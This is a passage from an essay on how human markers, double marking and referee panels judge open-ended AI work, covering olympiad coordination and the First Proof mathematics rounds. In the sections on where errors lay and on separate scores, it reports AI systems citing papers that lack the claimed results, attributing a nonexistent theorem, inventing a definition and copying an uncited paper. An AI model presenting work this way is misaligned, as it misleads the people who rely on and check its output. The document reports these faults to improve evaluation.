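Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, followed the exam boards' procedure more closely to study whether chatbots' replies to people in distress encourage dependence. Three experts wrote the rubric and set the reference scores. Seven graduate students in clinical fields scored a calibration set, attended a workshop on their disagreements and then scored independently again. The retained reviewers matched the experts 78.8% of the time, with an average weighted kappa of 0.65 to 0.67. For 6 of the 20 items, some neighbouring scores also counted as matches. The researchers seem to have dropped one of the seven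 reviewers, so the figures may reflect selection as well as training.

A lot of preparation can go into a task and its rubric. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that marked 400 people's interpretations of poems, made with or without AI help. Experts in teaching close reading designed the tasks and scoring rubrics, adapting both from an existing toolkit. The researchers then refined the instructions in four pilots of 20 to 100 people each, to make them clear and suitably difficult. They published the rubrics, so readers can see what the scores were meant to reward.

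### Disagreements that training can't settle

Markers may still disagree a good deal after several rounds of calibration. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who had been through several rounds reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 when rating people's skills at resolving conflict and managing projects. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) argues roughly that the disagreement left after training is legitimate difference of opinion. Its researchers clarified their guidelines using about 50 trial samples, and five people then labelled each item. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main problem. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, and with fewer labels they never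 could. The markers' reasons for their choices would be better evidence.

Suppose a reply advises a tenant with a weak case to negotiate a later moving date instead of fighting the eviction in court, and two of the housing lawyers score it 9 and 4. If the lawyer who gave 4 overlooked a sentence in the rubric that accepts negotiation when the case is weak, training will help, because the lawyer can learn the rule and apply it to the next reply.

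But perhaps both lawyers have read everything correctly, and one thinks good advice keeps the tenant out of court while the other thinks it defends the tenant's home for as long as the law allows. More practice can teach the second lawyer that the definitive mark is 9, but it can't teach them that 9 is right. That lawyer may give the expected mark on similar replies but return to the old standard when a reply raises something the samples did not cover. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had also trained together but still disagreed about what good care required.

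Whoever is in charge of the rubric has to choose one aim or ask for a separate score on each, as with the research proposal that combined a brilliant idea with a flawed test. Until they do, there is no rule that training can teach both lawyers to apply.

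## Double marking and independent judgement

Training helps markers agree more closely but doesn't remove all their mistakes and differences of opinion. Double marking, which combines two independent marks, cancels out some of those that remain. Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, describes how several English exam boards adopted it for essay subjects in the mid-twentieth century. By 2004 it had almost disappeared from school exams, though more and more universities were using it.

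### Turning two marks into one

In blind double marking, the second marker gets a clean copy of the work, with no marks or comments on it. Passing on the first marker's copy instead shows what the first marker noticed but makes the second opinion less independent. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, had examiners re-mark 200 GCSE English scripts in three ways. On clean copies, assistant examiners gave exactly the original mark 8% of the time, and senior examiners did so 3% of the time. Senior examiners who could see the original mark repeated it 36% of the time.

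The evaluator can average the two marks, or bring in a third marker when the gap exceeds a limit. Vidal Rodeiro sent a script to the principal examiner if the marks differed by more than a tenth of the available marks. In Classical Greek, where the questions had more specific answers, only 4% of the blind re-marks exceeded this limit. In English, 45% did, and 64% would have exceeded a limit half as large.

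The principal examiner's final mark was rarely the average of the two earlier marks. In English, this happened for only 23 of 202 disputed scripts. A large gap may well mean that one marker noticed something the other missed, so the third marker should find out why the marks differ. Averaging the two closest of the three marks is quicker but riskier. If two clinicians overlook a dose that is ten times too high and a third catches it, this rule discards the only mark that reflects the error. If the first two markers both overlook it, their marks will be close and nobody will call in a third.

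### How much a second marker adds

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single mark:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of markers and r is the reliability of one marker's marks, estimated from the correlation between two markers' marks. The formula assumes that markers are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. Averaging their marks then preserves real differences between pieces of work and divides the error variance by k.

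| One marker | Two markers | Three markers | Four markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Adding a second marker always improves reliability more than adding a third, but it helps little if the first marker was already very reliable. In a 1971 study of Australian biology essays, Lucas also found that the largest improvement came from going from one marker to two.

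Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes an experiment in which double marking improved reliability more than the formula predicts. In 1964, four experienced biology teachers each marked essay answers from 290 O-level scripts (the O level was a forerunner of the GCSE). Their marks correlated at 0.64 on average, so the formula predicts a reliability of 1.28/1.64, or 0.78, for pairs of teachers. The reported figure was 0.84, which is what the formula predicts for three markers.

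The most likely reason is that the pairs overlapped. According to Brooks, the experimenter paired each teacher with every other, which makes six pairs and fifteen possible comparisons between pairs. The same teacher appears on both sides in twelve of these comparisons. When the average of teachers A and B is compared with the average of A and C, A's quirks affect both averages and raise the correlation. If the teachers were equally accurate and spread their marks equally widely, overlapping pairs would correlate at 0.89, and the average for all fifteen comparisons would be 0.87. The reported 0.84 lies between 0.78 and 0.87. Chance is a poor explanation, because both correlations come from the same scripts. An evaluator comparing the average of two new markers with the average of another two should therefore expect a correlation of about 0.78.

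### Does averaging only manufacture agreement?

Cox objected in the 1960s that using several markers "is merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Cox was criticising a method Wiseman had published in 1949, in which teams of four teachers marked eleven-year-olds' compositions and added up their marks. Wiseman chose teachers who were consistent with their own earlier marks, and accepted that they might disagree with one another. The method's reliability was as high as 0.946, but Lucas later questioned whether this figure measured agreement between markers or only each marker's consistency over time.

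Four judges with fixed tastes that have nothing in common would award the same total next month, but another four would award a quite different one. Pilliner replied to Cox in 1969 that the objection holds only in cases like this, where markers are very consistent individually but agree poorly. If they agree fairly well, their total reflects a real consensus, and a larger team measures it more reliably. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer, as long as r is the correlation between different markers. When r is 0, the average of a hundred markers still has a reliability of 0.

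Pilliner's reply answers Cox, but a consensus can still be wrong. Suppose the marks for AI-written reports vary for three reasons. Real quality contributes a variance of 4, a liking for fluent prose that all the markers share contributes 2, and each marker's own errors contribute 4. Suppose also that fluency is unrelated to quality. Two markers' marks then correlate at 6/10, or 0.60, because the shared taste counts as agreement. Averaging ten markers' marks reduces the variance from their own errors to 0.4 and raises reliability to 0.94. But the correlation between marks and real quality rises only from 0.63 to 0.79, and no number of similar markers could raise it above 0.82.

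The evaluator has to change who marks or what they look at to reduce an error that markers share. A statistician and a doctor reading the same AI-written trial plan are less likely to overlook the same fault than two doctors are. Wiseman wanted different viewpoints on a composition for a similar reason. But the statistician and the doctor may disagree because they are judging different things, and separate scores for the statistics and the medicine would then be more useful than an average.

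### Why the evidence turned

Studies from the 1940s to the 1980s found that double marking produced large gains in consistency. In a 1976 study, Wood and Quinn had ten examiners mark the same 100 English essays, which allowed 45 pairs. Even the least consistent pair was more consistent than the best single examiner.

Later studies found much smaller gains. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, had 16 examiners in each of two subjects mark clean copies of the same 100 scripts. When Fearnley averaged the marks of random pairs of examiners, the typical gap from a senior examiner's mark fell from 3.9 to 3.1 out of 54 in English, and from 5.2 to 4.5 out of 55 in business studies. Fearnley doubted that a gain of less than one mark, or about a sixth of a grade, was worth the cost. Ofqual summarises an unpublished analysis by Black of 512,224 marks from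 live exams in six subjects, mostly essay subjects such as English literature. Black found that double marking improved reliability only slightly and hardly changed a student's chance of getting the right grade.

The contrast comes partly from what the researchers measured. The early studies mostly reported correlations or consistency, and even then the effect on grades was modest. One exam board checked its double-marked general studies A level in 1969 and found that about 7% of students would have received a different grade from either marker alone.

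Ofqual suggests that changes to the exams since the 1980s may also be responsible. Examiners agree more on structured questions than on essays, as Bramley notes, so a second marker has less to correct. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, blind re-marks by assistant examiners correlated with the original marks at 0.95 in Greek and 0.70 in English. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a second marker would raise reliability by 0.02 in Greek and 0.13 in English. However, more structured questions can't explain Fearnley's result, because Fearnley chose papers for their unreliable marking.

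Black analysed marks for single questions, where a second marker can reduce the error by only a fraction of a mark. Splitting scripts between examiners also gives some of the benefit of double marking. Suppose a paper has five essays, and for each one an examiner's severity typically adds an error of 1 mark and everything else an error of 2. If one examiner marks the whole script, the same severity error affects all five essays, and the typical error in the total is 6.7 marks. If a different examiner marks each essay, it is 5.0, almost as low as the 4.7 that two examiners would achieve by each marking the whole script. Double marking each essay in a split script would still cut the typical error from 5.0 to 3.5, a smaller gain than for scripts that aren't split.

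The most important reason for Fearnley's result seems to be that the marks were compared with those of one senior examiner. The examiners were on average more generous than the senior examiner, by 1.5 marks in English and 2.8 in business studies, and averaging can't remove a difference in severity that most of them share. Even averaging the marks of an unlimited number of such examiners could have reduced the gap by at most 2.4 marks in either subject. Adding a second marker achieved about 30% of that reduction.

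The senior examiner's mark was an uncertain standard too. Fearnley had a second senior examiner mark the scripts, and the two seniors' marks correlated at 0.86 in English and only 0.77 in business studies. The averages of two large panels of ordinary examiners correlated at 0.98 in both subjects, but in business studies one panel's average was 2.6 marks higher than the other's for the same scripts. Two large panels can therefore agree almost perfectly on which AI model is best and still disagree about whether any model passes.

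### Many ordinary markers or one expert

In Cambridge research, the pooled marks of three or more ordinary examiners tended to predict students' other results better than a principal examiner's marks did. The advantage was largest on papers with a few long questions, which most resemble open-ended AI work.

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, looked for a way to make it practical for several examiners to mark each essay. They simplified the rubric for a GCSE English essay so that examiners chose only a level for each of two qualities, not an exact mark within it. Ten experienced examiners took part, and five of them marked each of 150 essays. Walland and Benton then compared the marks with each student's mark for a similar essay in another exam.

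| Rubric | Markers per essay | Reliability | Correlation with other essay | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Levels only | 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 104 |
| Levels only | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Levels only | 4 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 209 |
| Levels only | 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 261 |
| Full rubric | 1 | not measured | 0.63 | 149 |

The reliabilities match the Spearman-Brown formula almost exactly, but this is weak support for it because Walland and Benton estimated them with a statistical model that works in much the same way. The correlations with the other essay are a better test. If extra markers remove only random error, these correlations should rise with the square root of the reliability, from 0.62 to 0.69, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. The actual figures are within about 0.01 of these predictions, so averaging seems to have removed real error. The test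 can't detect an error that affects both essays, such as a tendency to overrate fluent writing.

Three quick markings took about as long as one careful marking and predicted the mark on the other essay better. But the times leave out training, and the time for the full rubric comes from live exams, where examiners may work differently than in an experiment. The saving might also be much smaller for AI work, because a researcher who needs three days to read a paper won't save much time by choosing between four levels instead of sixteen marks.

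More markers can replace expertise only if they can recognise what an expert would. The maths and physics graduates who had never marked before nearly could. Their accuracy differed significantly from that of experienced examiners on only one of 20 maths questions and two of 13 physics questions, according to an article by Suto and Nádas in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2007). But they had relevant degrees, a rubric and a meeting with the principal examiner. A rubric could not have given ten general machine-learning researchers Nguyen's experience of which signals fail in the detector problem.

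Giving more weight to confident markers would also be risky, because among the physics graduates, the more confident ones tended to be less accurate. Adding a much weaker second marker can make the result worse. If two markers' errors are independent, their average is less accurate than the better marker alone when the weaker marker's error variance is more than three times the better marker's.

### When AI work repays a second marker

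England's exam boards processed around 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012, so marking them all twice would have required a huge number of new examiners. Ofqual concluded that better questions and rubrics would improve marking more cheaply. Double marking would cost far less for an evaluator with 30 AI-written reports, who also needs some second marks to measure reliability at all. At least a random sample of outputs should therefore have two blind markers.

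Whether to double mark the rest depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate a model's average score and has a budget of 40 markings. The reports' true marks have a variance of 4, as do the markers' errors, and each report goes to markers picked at random from a large pool. Marking 20 reports twice leaves a typical error of 0.55 marks in the model's average, while marking 40 reports once leaves 0.45. If new reports are easy to produce, marking more of them is better. Brooks mentions the equivalent for exams, which is to make the test longer instead of marking it twice.

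A second marker is more useful when outputs are scarce or when the decision concerns one particular output. If a safety plan deserves 11 out of 20 and the pass mark is 12, one marker with a typical error of 2 marks would wrongly pass it 31% of the time. Averaging the marks of two such markers would reduce this to 24%, and averaging four would reduce it to 16%. A plan that deserves 6 would almost never pass, even with one marker. The evaluator can save money by giving every plan one marker and adding more only for plans near the pass mark, but should also double mark some plans with clear results, in case the first marker made a large mistake.

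If markers disagree because each overlooks different details in a long proof, averaging their marks helps, and comparing their reasons helps more. If they disagree about what counts as good, someone has to decide on the standard, and averaging doesn't do that. The psychiatrists' reliability on the chatbots' disclaimers was so low (0.087) that, by the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take 42 of them to reach 0.80, and their average would still mix incompatible standards.

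An autograder can serve as an inexpensive second marker. Ofqual mentions a 2004 suggestion to have a person and a computer program mark each script. The pair is useful only if the two make different mistakes. An autograder trained on human marks may share the markers' preference for fluent prose, and one built on the same model that wrote the output may accept a false claim in it. The evaluator can check for shared mistakes by planting known errors in some outputs and counting how often the person and the autograder both miss them.

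### What markers must not see

Until markers have submitted their own marks, they should not discuss the work or see each other's scores or comments, a running average, or the autograder's verdict. Two markers who talk over lunch about a suspicious result may both be right about it, but their opinions are no longer independent. Software can enforce part of this by locking each marker's score before showing them any others.

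The evaluator should assign markers to outputs at random. Wood and Quinn found that deliberately chosen pairs of markers did no better than random ones, and so did Fearnley, who had tried to match harsh markers with lenient ones. Changing the pairs from one output to the next also helps to identify harsh markers, since each marker's scores can be compared with those of several colleagues.

Hiding the models' names matters during marking as well as when someone revises the rubric. A marker who has heard that a new model is excellent may read an unclear step as a clever shortcut, but read the same step from an older model as a mistake. The evaluator should also check the file details for names and put all outputs in the same layout. Rewriting the prose to disguise its source would go too far, because it could repair or damage the work the markers are judging.

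It is harder to hide whether the author is human. If every output comes from an AI model, the markers will soon guess this, whatever the evaluator tells them. Mixing in human work on the same tasks makes the author less obvious and shows what score a competent person would get. Markers may still recognise some AI writing by its style, so after they score each output, the evaluator should ask them who they think wrote it. A link between their guesses and scores would not prove bias, since a marker might guess "AI" because the work is poor.

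To measure the bias directly, the evaluator can give the same report to two random groups of markers, with a label that names a human author for one group and an AI model for the other. The markers should know beforehand that some labels may be false. With 20 markers in each group and a typical error of 2 marks, the difference between the groups' averages would have a typical error of about 0.6. One report could therefore reveal a bias of two marks, but detecting a bias of half a mark would probably take several reports.

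Some rubric items depend on who wrote the reply. For example, a rule that chatbots must say they are not professionals would make no sense for a reply from a psychiatrist. The evaluator can have someone else score such items separately, so that the blind markers don't need to know who wrote the reply.

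## How olympiads and referee panels judge proofs, including those by AI

AI companies now quote scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, as evidence of what their models can do. Each country sends up to six students, who spend two days writing solutions to six problems worth 7 points each. In a process called coordination, the country's team leader, who wants the students to do well, must then agree on every score with markers from the host country. For research-level problems, a project called First Proof has instead used panels of specialist referees, who work much as a mathematics journal's referees do.

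### Agreeing a score with the student's advocate

Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, a chief coordinator oversees the writing of the rubrics, and a jury consisting of the team leaders approves them before the contest. Each problem has a captain and its own group of coordinators. The leaders read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators read them separately using the same rubric. Two coordinators then meet the leader, and usually the deputy, to go through that country's solutions to one problem. If they agree on a score, they sign it. Otherwise the case goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury, which settles the score after hearing the chief coordinator's recommendation. Because the host country supplies the coordinators, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem mark the host's scripts, with the captain's help.

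vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, described the work from the coordinators' side. (vEnhance is the online name of Evan Chen, who also wrote the advice for problem captains at the US Ersatz Math Olympiad.) One 2024 problem asked how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid with hidden monsters in it. The coordinators had to write the rubric before seeing any scripts, so they began by solving the problem themselves. They managed to prove that every optimal strategy has the same basic shape, which told them what a correct solution would look like. The rubric gave 1 point for each of two ideas, and most scripts got 0, 1 or 7.

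The rubric for a 2025 problem about functions fitted the scripts less well. The coordinators argued at length about a deduction that vEnhance thinks they never needed to apply. But they had not prepared for students whose example was right except at a single value, or who gave a wrong final answer because of a small, fixable slip.

One group handles each problem for every country, so the same reading of the rubric applies to all students. If the group is harsh, everybody loses points and the ranking hardly changes. The 2025 rubric was harsh, and several times vEnhance had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it was that strict. But nobody reads every script. vEnhance's table had about 100 scripts from a contest with more than 600 students, so the captain has to keep several tables consistent.

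The leader reads each script looking for merit, a role that exam boards lack. A coordinator with 100 scripts to finish by the morning can miss a correct idea in a badly organised solution, and may not know the language it is written in. The leader can translate the solution and point to the line where the idea appears. Coordinators can then correct an error of procedure or attention before the score is final, rather than months later, after a complaint.

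Advocacy also biases scores upward, because leaders have little reason to contest a score that is too high. Suppose coordinators initially give one script in ten a point too few and one in ten a point too many. If leaders get every low score corrected and leave the high ones alone, the average is 0.1 points too high. The bias is small if every leader is equally good at arguing, but a country with an inexperienced leader keeps more of the scores that were too low. Coordinators also have a reason to give way. Their 2024 briefing stressed that leaders who have a pleasant coordination go home thinking it was a good olympiad.

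Disputes over scores seldom reach the jury. Imre Leader, the chief coordinator in 2024, said that no case had come close to needing it. This could mean that the scores were sound, or that leaders gave up arguments they might have won. The IMO publishes agreed scores without the marks each side started from, so outsiders can't calculate how reliable the first readings were.

An AI company could act as team leader for its own model, but it has far more money at stake than a team leader does. An evaluator could get most of the benefit by having an independent specialist write the best case for raising each low score. To avoid biasing the scores upward, another specialist should write the best case for lowering each high score.

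### AI entries at the olympiads

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, the lowest score that earned a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Official coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, using the same criteria as for the students. OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to mark each proof independently and then settle on a unanimous score.

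Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on the olympiad, objected that the IMO has an official rubric that outsiders can't see, and that nobody could claim a medal without being marked against it. One lost point would have turned OpenAI's gold into a silver.

The objection has some force because a model needed full marks on all five proofs to reach the boundary of 35. If official coordinators had a 5% chance of taking a point off each proof, official marking would have confirmed a 35 from another panel only 77% of the time. An outside panel could not have known how strict the coordinators would be on the problem about functions. OpenAI had also chosen the judges of its own entry.

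But the rubric matters much less for a complete proof than for a flawed one. Coordinators need it to decide whether an example that fails at one value deserves 6 points or 4, but a proof with no faults gets 7 under any sensible rubric. Not having the official rubric was therefore a weak reason to dismiss OpenAI's score, though it was a good reason to check the proofs. OpenAI had published them, so a critic could have shown the score was wrong by finding a gap.

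vEnhance finds comparing models with medallists more distracting than helpful. The jury sets the medal boundaries so that at most about half of the contestants win a medal, so a gold depends on how that year's students did as well as on the solutions. In 2025 the first five problems were unusually accessible and the sixth was very hard, and 45 students tied on 35. A score of 35 is therefore little evidence of how a model would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

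In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's problems. A single point matters less to a claim like this, since a student with 41 would almost certainly still have won gold. But the claim still depends on the marking, which readers can judge if a company names its markers, states whether they had the official rubric, and publishes the proofs.

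In March 2025, MathArena, a project led from ETH Zurich, gave leading models the six problems of the USA's national olympiad shortly after the contest. Former olympiad contestants marked the proofs, two of them working independently on each solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model less than 5%. Two AI models that marked the same solutions inflated the scores by as much as twenty times. The scores soon went out of date. OpenAI and DeepMind reached 35 points at the IMO four months later, and by October 2026 a single prompt to a public model was enough to solve most of a set of research problems. The marking procedure remains useful, and First Proof also relies on at least two human markers for each proof, for problems that few people in the world are qualified to mark.

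### A round without grades

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten but kept the answers private while the public had a week to try the questions with AI. Their *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026) then gave the solutions and discussed the best answers they had obtained from public AI systems, to help specialists assess such answers. They did not grade the submissions, leaving people in an online forum to discuss them and form their own views of which were correct.

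It was also unclear whose work the submissions were. Scientific American reported that several seemed to come from week-long dialogues with a model, which mathematicians had checked. OpenAI said it had run its model with limited human supervision and had sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that looked promising. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that this was strictly against the rules, although the organisers had not enforced any. Even perfect marking could not have resolved this, because a referee can establish that a proof is correct without learning how much a model could have done alone.

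### Blind referees in June 2026

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems for the next round themselves, with no human help during the run. Nature described this round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems that were not in the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its work. They were ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly in Zurich, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus, from Princeton. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from producing a solution to one of the ten problems, which left 39 solutions to mark.

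Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names. They gave each solution to two referees, or three if it looked intricate. If all thirty worked both days, the marking took 60 days of specialist time, or about a day and a half for each solution, which was at most 12 pages long.

The referees chose from four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any objections concern style
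- **Minor revisions:** a few errors that someone can readily correct
- **Major revisions:** a flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix
- **Reject:** a strategy that is not clearly salvageable

The first two grades counted as a pass. When some referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began, the editors told them to treat an error as minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. This test is easier to apply than a phrase like "small gap", because referees know from refereeing for journals when they would ask to see a paper again. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

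The referees were not told which system had written each solution, but they knew it was an AI. Their comments mention "the AI", and the editors mixed in no human solutions. Each human solution was checked separately by one referee, so the AI solutions were marked more thoroughly.

The people who set the problems had suggested the referees, and at least one of them seems to have served as one. A referee on the second problem was shocked that a solution cited other papers but not "mine", and the missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Like the researchers who judged AI answers to their own unpublished questions, this referee knew the problem intimately but also had a rival answer. That does not seem to have hurt the system much, because the solution still passed.

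### How often the referees agreed

The editors' summaries show how the referees graded 24 of the 39 solutions. In the table, "× 3" means three referees gave the same grade. Brackets mark the editors' final verdict where a summary does not give every referee's grade.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Flawless, minor | Minor × 3 | Minor × 2 | Reject × 2 |
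| 2. Discrete geometry | (Minor) | (Minor) | (Minor) | (Reject) |
| 3. Probability | Minor × 3 | Reject × 3 | Reject × 2 | Reject × 2 |
| 4. Metric geometry | (Reject) | (Reject) | (Reject) | (Reject) |
| 5. Random equations | Flawless × 3 | Reject × 3 | Reject × 3 | (Reject) |
| 6. Lattices | No solution | (Flawless) | (Flawless) | Reject × 3 |
| 7. Topology | (Flawless) | (Minor) | (Flawless) | (Minor) |
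| 8. Matroids | Major or reject | Major × 2 | Reject, all | Reject, all |
| 9. Combinatorics | Minor × 2 | Minor × 3 | Minor × 2 | Reject × 3 |
| 10. Operator algebras | Major × 2 | Reject × 2 | Major × 3 | Reject, all |

The referees were unanimous on 22 of the 24, or 92%. If pairs of referees had assigned grades at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 40% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.86. Agreement over all 39 solutions could be anywhere from 56%, if the referees split on all of the other 15, to 95%, if they were unanimous on all of them. Editors may be more likely to spell out the grades when everyone agrees.

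Neither of the known splits affected whether a solution passed. Both referees considered ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem mathematically correct, but one thought it flawless apart from a misleading overview and the other wanted clearer wording. On the eighth problem, the referees debated whether a ProofCouncil solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, but both grades were fails. This compares very well with NeurIPS, whose two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions.

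Part of the difference is that whether a proof works is a clearer question than whether a paper is good enough for a conference. The referees had also spent two days together. They could ask one another about the mathematics, though only for clarification, and according to the summaries they debated some solutions and reached a consensus on others. Their grades are therefore less independent than those of examiners who mark unmarked copies at home. Many of the failures were also easy to spot, since six of the 13 rejected solutions in this group addressed a false or different statement or openly left the proof unfinished.

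### How the editors settled a split

The editors read the reports and chose a single verdict, without averaging. In both known cases where the referees disagreed, the editors chose the lower grade, which was minor revisions for the first problem and rejection for the eighth.

The grades needed a clearer rule for cases like the eighth problem. ProofCouncil's proof depended on a claim that it attributed to published work. One of the papers it cited proves only a special case, the other is irrelevant, and the claim is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a long time on it and came up with ideas for proving it. A solution that specialists think they could probably repair with a lot of work sounds like one that needs major revisions. But the missing step was so large that the referees could call the strategy "clearly salvageable" only by trusting that a proof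 existed, though nobody had found one.

This is definitional uncertainty, since the referees agreed about what was missing. The editors' test of whether the referee can see the correction could not help, because it separates minor revisions from major ones. A similar test for the boundary between major revisions and rejection might be whether the referee could outline the repair in a page. Without such a test, another referee on the tenth problem placed a solution between those two grades and had to pick one.

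### Where the errors were

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI solutions often covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. Some justified this step by appeal to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. In the most blatant case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a quoted theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

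Some errors were much harder to find. The fifth problem asked whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that it can't, but its proof cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with possible exceptions of probability zero. Handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

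A marker who reads such a proof from beginning to end will spend most of the time on pages that don't matter. A better approach is to work out which step should be hardest, then go straight to it and open every paper cited there. A rubric that awards points for each completed step would suit these proofs badly, because most of their steps are correct.

The fifth problem also shows why comparing final answers is no substitute for marking proofs. An autograder that checked only the conclusion would have accepted ChatGPT's answer, which all three referees rejected. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports using a second language model to compare the results of a system called Ansatz on a later First Proof round with the published answers, and notes that these comparisons are not reviews of the proofs.

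### Separate scores and negative marks

The June grades put different kinds of fault in the same category. ProofCouncil's solution to the second problem followed Schwartz's published paper line by line in places, down to its terminology and labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author's paper for this. Under the editors' rule, the solution got minor revisions, the same grade as a solution whose only fault was unclear wording.

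For the October 2026 round, thirty referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work). They scored correctness from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank answer or a partial result presented as such scored zero. The organisers wanted to penalise systems for wasting the referees' time. If a correct proof earns 1 and a hopeless one −1, a system should submit only when its proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

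| System | Problems passed (of 10) |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and passed three of the other five. Humanize runs on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. But the number of passes doesn't show the benefit of leaving a problem blank, because a blank and a bad proof both count as failures. A developer who expects the press to report only passes still has an incentive to answer every problem. For the penalty for bad proofs to matter, the organisers would have to report the average score at least as prominently as the number of passes.

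A solution passed if its average correctness score was 0.5 or more. This rule is simpler than asking editors for a verdict, but it can hide a serious disagreement. If one referee gives a proof 1 and another gives it 0, the proof passes with an average of 0.5, although someone should first find out which referee is right.

Separate scores showed weaknesses that a pass alone would have hidden. First Proof (2026) reported in a press release that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Four of ProofCouncil's solutions got full marks for exposition, but about a third had a negative average.

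The press release also states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. OpenAI's model did go from five passes in June to seven in October. ProofCouncil had only six passes in June, so its stated gain of two seems to add to its June total the problem for which it produced nothing. ProofCouncil relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem, and did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. It is therefore reasonable to guess that ProofCouncil would have solved it too, but counting it gives a mark for work that nobody saw. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best result in June at "six or seven". Both the problems and the rubric had changed by October, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds into one success rate.

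### What a proof checker takes over

Referees spend much of their time checking whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. A computer can do this if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. Someone first writes the definitions and the statement in that language, and then a person or an AI writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, and it contains no placeholders or extra assumptions, the statement follows from the definitions.

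A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof, including those in appendices, and confident prose doesn't affect the result. It therefore removes the attentional errors and much of the inferential uncertainty that affect human markers. Referees provide less assurance. Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of mathematics journals and studied more than 100 referee reports, and found that mathematicians value peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty", while acknowledging that it does not guarantee correctness.

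The most prominent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 after working with Anthropic's model Claude. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and several independently written checkers had accepted it, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its main library issued a joint statement certifying the proof, although no journal had refereed it.

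Formal checking would have caught several of the errors in the June round. A formal proof checker does not accept "standard arguments" as a reason, and it would have rejected the theorem that ChatGPT attributed to an earlier paper unless ChatGPT had proved it or listed it as an assumption. It would also have rejected the false claim about exceptions of probability zero.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

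Other errors from June could have passed a formal check. On the tenth problem, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and based its argument on it. On the fourth, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question. If the system also writes the formal statement, a proof checker can correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

Errors in translating a problem into a formal statement can be subtle. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A translator who overlooks this may write a statement that is true for a reason unrelated to the original problem. A statement about all objects that satisfy contradictory conditions is also true, because no such objects exist.

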